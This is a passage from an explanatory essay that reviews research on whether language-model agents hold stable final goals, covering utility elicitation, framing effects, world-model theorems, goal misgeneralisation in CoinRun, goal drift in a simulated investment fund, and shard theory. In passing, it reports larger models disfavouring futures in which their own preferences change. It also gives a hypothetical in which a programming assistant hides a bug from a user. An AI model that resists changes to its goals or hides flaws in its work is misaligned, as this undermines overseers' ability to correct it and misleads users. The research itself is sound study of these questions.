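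Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well below the 100% expected of an agent that always maximises utility, though a model answering freely may not consider every painting.

Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. An agent that protects its final goals would give similar ratings, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their preferences. In fact, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions, its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

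They also found that GPT-4o discounts future money *hyperbolically*, as people tend to. For example, if an agent values a sum delayed by *t* months at 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of its face value, it would take $1,000 today over $1,080 next month, because the later payment is worth only $982 to it now. If both payments were a year further away, they would be worth $455 and $470, so the agent would plan to wait for the larger one. A year later it would switch to the smaller one without having learned anything new. A system that really valued money in this way would have to prevent itself from abandoning its plans later.

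### From answers to behaviour

Critics of this work doubt that a model's stated choices reveal a general set of values. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, or put the questions after long stretches of programming work.

Some changes in wording have larger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two logically equivalent versions of a scenario, using 1,640 responses to each. Models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% of responses to the other. An agent that chose only by outcomes would have no reason to respond differently. The study used one fixed pair of wordings, so it doesn't show how common effects of this size are, but it does show that a ranking can survive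 a change in the question and still depend on how the situation is described. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues likewise found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

Researchers can also infer preferences from what models do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. This is evidence against reading a model's final goals from its answers to a questionnaire, although its actions may still follow some other utility function. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence when they assessed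 revealed preferences directly.

It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks, with no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* similarly describes a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour, even though the fitted utilities predict stated choices well. If a model values an outcome and believes that a good answer will bring it about, some of that value should flow back to giving a good answer.

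A failure of this kind could occur because the model assigns a low probability to the promise being kept, or because it is already performing as well as it can. If neither is true, the model's ranking of outcomes isn't connected to its actions in the way a causal goal system requires.

### What competence proves about world models

A causal goal system also needs predictions. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

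The farmer's barometer shows why. Suppose he doesn't irrigate when the needle is low, and someone tells him that a child has pushed it down. He should now irrigate, but he will realise this only if he knows that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

Each change of this sort tests a different part of what the agent knows. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent chooses perfectly after every such change, someone who sees only its choices can almost always reconstruct the whole network of causes that affect its utility. If the agent loses a little utility by choosing imperfectly, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

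The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the farmer's irrigation doesn't affect the weather. This leaves out most planning, where the agent acts to change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

Richens and colleagues cover agents that do act on their surroundings, but they study new goals instead of changed environments. Their agent receives a goal made up of several stages, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the kettle. It succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, for every goal of up to *n* stages. Its choices then determine the probability P of each one-step transition in the environment, with an error of at most

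√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle 51 stages, and about 0.011 if it can handle 5,001.

The method resembles Ramsey's idea of inferring people's beliefs from the bets they accept. For example, someone might offer a robot a choice between two goals for a lever that sometimes opens a door: that the door opens more than *k* times in 100 pulls, or that it opens *k* times or fewer. If the robot picks the first goal whenever *k* is below 70 and the second whenever *k* is higher, its choices alone show that it is acting as though the lever works about 70% of the time.

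The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to environments the agent can observe only partly. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But an agent that only has to achieve immediate results doesn't need a world model. It can learn which action is best, and its choices need not reveal how likely each result is.

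These theorems make it likely that a system which can carry out long and varied tasks has something like predictive links, but they don't show that it has final goals. Both proofs take the goal as known and infer the model from the agent's behaviour. Inferring the goal would require knowing both the behaviour and the model. An agent that competently pursues any goal someone gives it has shown only that it can pursue goals. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

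### Goals that matched only in training

A more accurate world model can make a bad goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a separate estimate of reward. If that estimate is biased, improving the agent's predictions may only help it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

This problem is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) was the first academic work to focus on it. The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so running to the right earned as much reward as looking for the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin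 and carried on to the end.

The training data did not distinguish the two goals, just as scenes in which every happy person smiles don't distinguish happiness from smiling. Training on more varied levels helped. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective as well. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, and the agent that runs right gets nothing there. It still earns 99.9% of the possible reward on average, so ordinary training, which maximises average reward, does little to correct it. Training that minimises the agent's *largest* shortfall on any level would give that one failure full weight.

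In theory, agents trained in this second way avoid the problem even if training is imperfect. In experiments with simple grids, existing methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policies the theory calls for. Either way, at least a few training levels must be ones where the two goals require different actions.

It isn't clear whether the CoinRun agent valued the right-hand end of the level, since a habit of running right would produce the same behavior. A better test would involve something that is useful only as a means and then stops being useful.

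Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, set up such a case for GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model moves through a grid towards a goal square and sees the whole grid as text. In some grids it needs a key to open a door, while in others the key does nothing:

| Grid | Runs in which the model picked up the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
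|---|---|---|
| Locked door in the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The model mostly did what a causal goal system should. It always fetched the key when it needed it and usually left it alone when there was no door. But it still tended to move towards the key when it had no use for it. The model picks up the key just by entering its square, so some of the 17% could be accidents, but 75% of its wrong moves in that grid were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, choosing the one with the key 67.3% of the time would be harmless by itself. However, the model reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key, where it succeeded 75.5% of the time.

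Arghal and colleagues also trained *probes*, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, along with plans several moves long. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, which suggests that its behaviour depends on some representation of where it is going. The evidence comes from one small model on a simple task, and the model's moves were less accurate on larger and more cluttered grids.

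### Goals that drift

The useless key had no value from the start. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) instead tested what happens when a model has spent a long time on a subgoal that then ends. They were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which a means becomes an end.

The models managed a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions might set the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but tell the model to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. The model was then supposed to sell its high-emission shares and buy cleaner ones. The researchers compared its investments with those of a model that had pursued low emissions throughout. If that model put 80% of its available money into clean shares and the tested model put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

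In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after pursuing profit for 64 simulated quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Models failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

Arike and colleagues also tested models without a temporary goal, by sending them news stories and emails that argued for a rival aim. With simple instructions, models told to maximise profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions had scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the model firmly that it had one goal and should ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

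To find out why models drifted after the temporary goal, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. They then filled the model's earlier replies with random text. The more random text there was, the worse the models did afterwards, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be affected most. The models seem to have been partly copying their own past behaviour, although most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

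If this explanation is right, the model kept buying and holding the same shares because the record showed it doing so, not because it had come to value profit for its own sake. This is more like the AI that said "six-thirteen" at 7:13 than a change of final goal.

The emails worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, for instance by saying that higher profits would help pension funds. Developers train models to have these qualities, so a model that gave way might instead have been pursuing a broader aim and treating the goal in its instructions as only one means to it. The experiment can't settle this, because it measured adherence to goals given in a prompt, not to any acquired in training. Arike and colleagues also advise against using the test to compare later models, since the best model already scored close to zero. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) continues this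 research and argues that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals.

### Many drives instead of one utility function

*Shard theory*, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set out in 2022, gives a different account of what training produces. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so that they have more influence in similar situations. This produces a collection of *shards*, drives that are active only in some contexts. In CoinRun, one shard might push the agent to the right, another towards a nearby coin and a third away from a pit. None of these shards needs to get its value from a final goal.

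Turner and colleagues found some support for this in 2023, in a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how far away the cheese was. The researchers identified eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by altering them.

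Having many drives doesn't rule out a causal goal system. An agent can have several final goals, combined in its utility function as a weighted sum. The disagreement is about whether the weights stay fixed. Suppose a programming assistant finds a bug in its own work. Reporting the bug scores 10 for honesty and 0 for pleasing the user, while hiding it scores 0 for honesty and 15 for pleasing the user. If honesty has a weight of 2 and pleasing the user a weight of 1, reporting scores higher, 20 to 15. If a friendlier conversation swaps the weights, hiding scores higher, 30 to 10, although the outcomes are the same.

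A defender of utility functions can treat "hiding a bug in a friendly conversation" and "hiding a bug in a formal one" as different outcomes with different values. Any behavior can be made to fit a utility function this way, but a function that needs a separate entry for each kind of conversation can't predict what the model will do in a new kind.

Framing effects are easier to explain with shifting weights than with a single ranking, but the opposite is true of the accurate predictions of held-out choices, at least while the context stays the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences, which is roughly what shard theory would predict.

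Larger models had fewer cycles and more consistent utilities, which counts against shard theory. Training that rewards good results on long tasks should also make agents more consistent, because inconsistency can lose reward. For example, an agent whose weights shift might pay $1 to swap A for B in one context and $1 to swap B for A in another, ending up with A again and $2 less. But training can weaken only habits that lose reward during training, and the agent that ran past the coin had never lost reward by running right.
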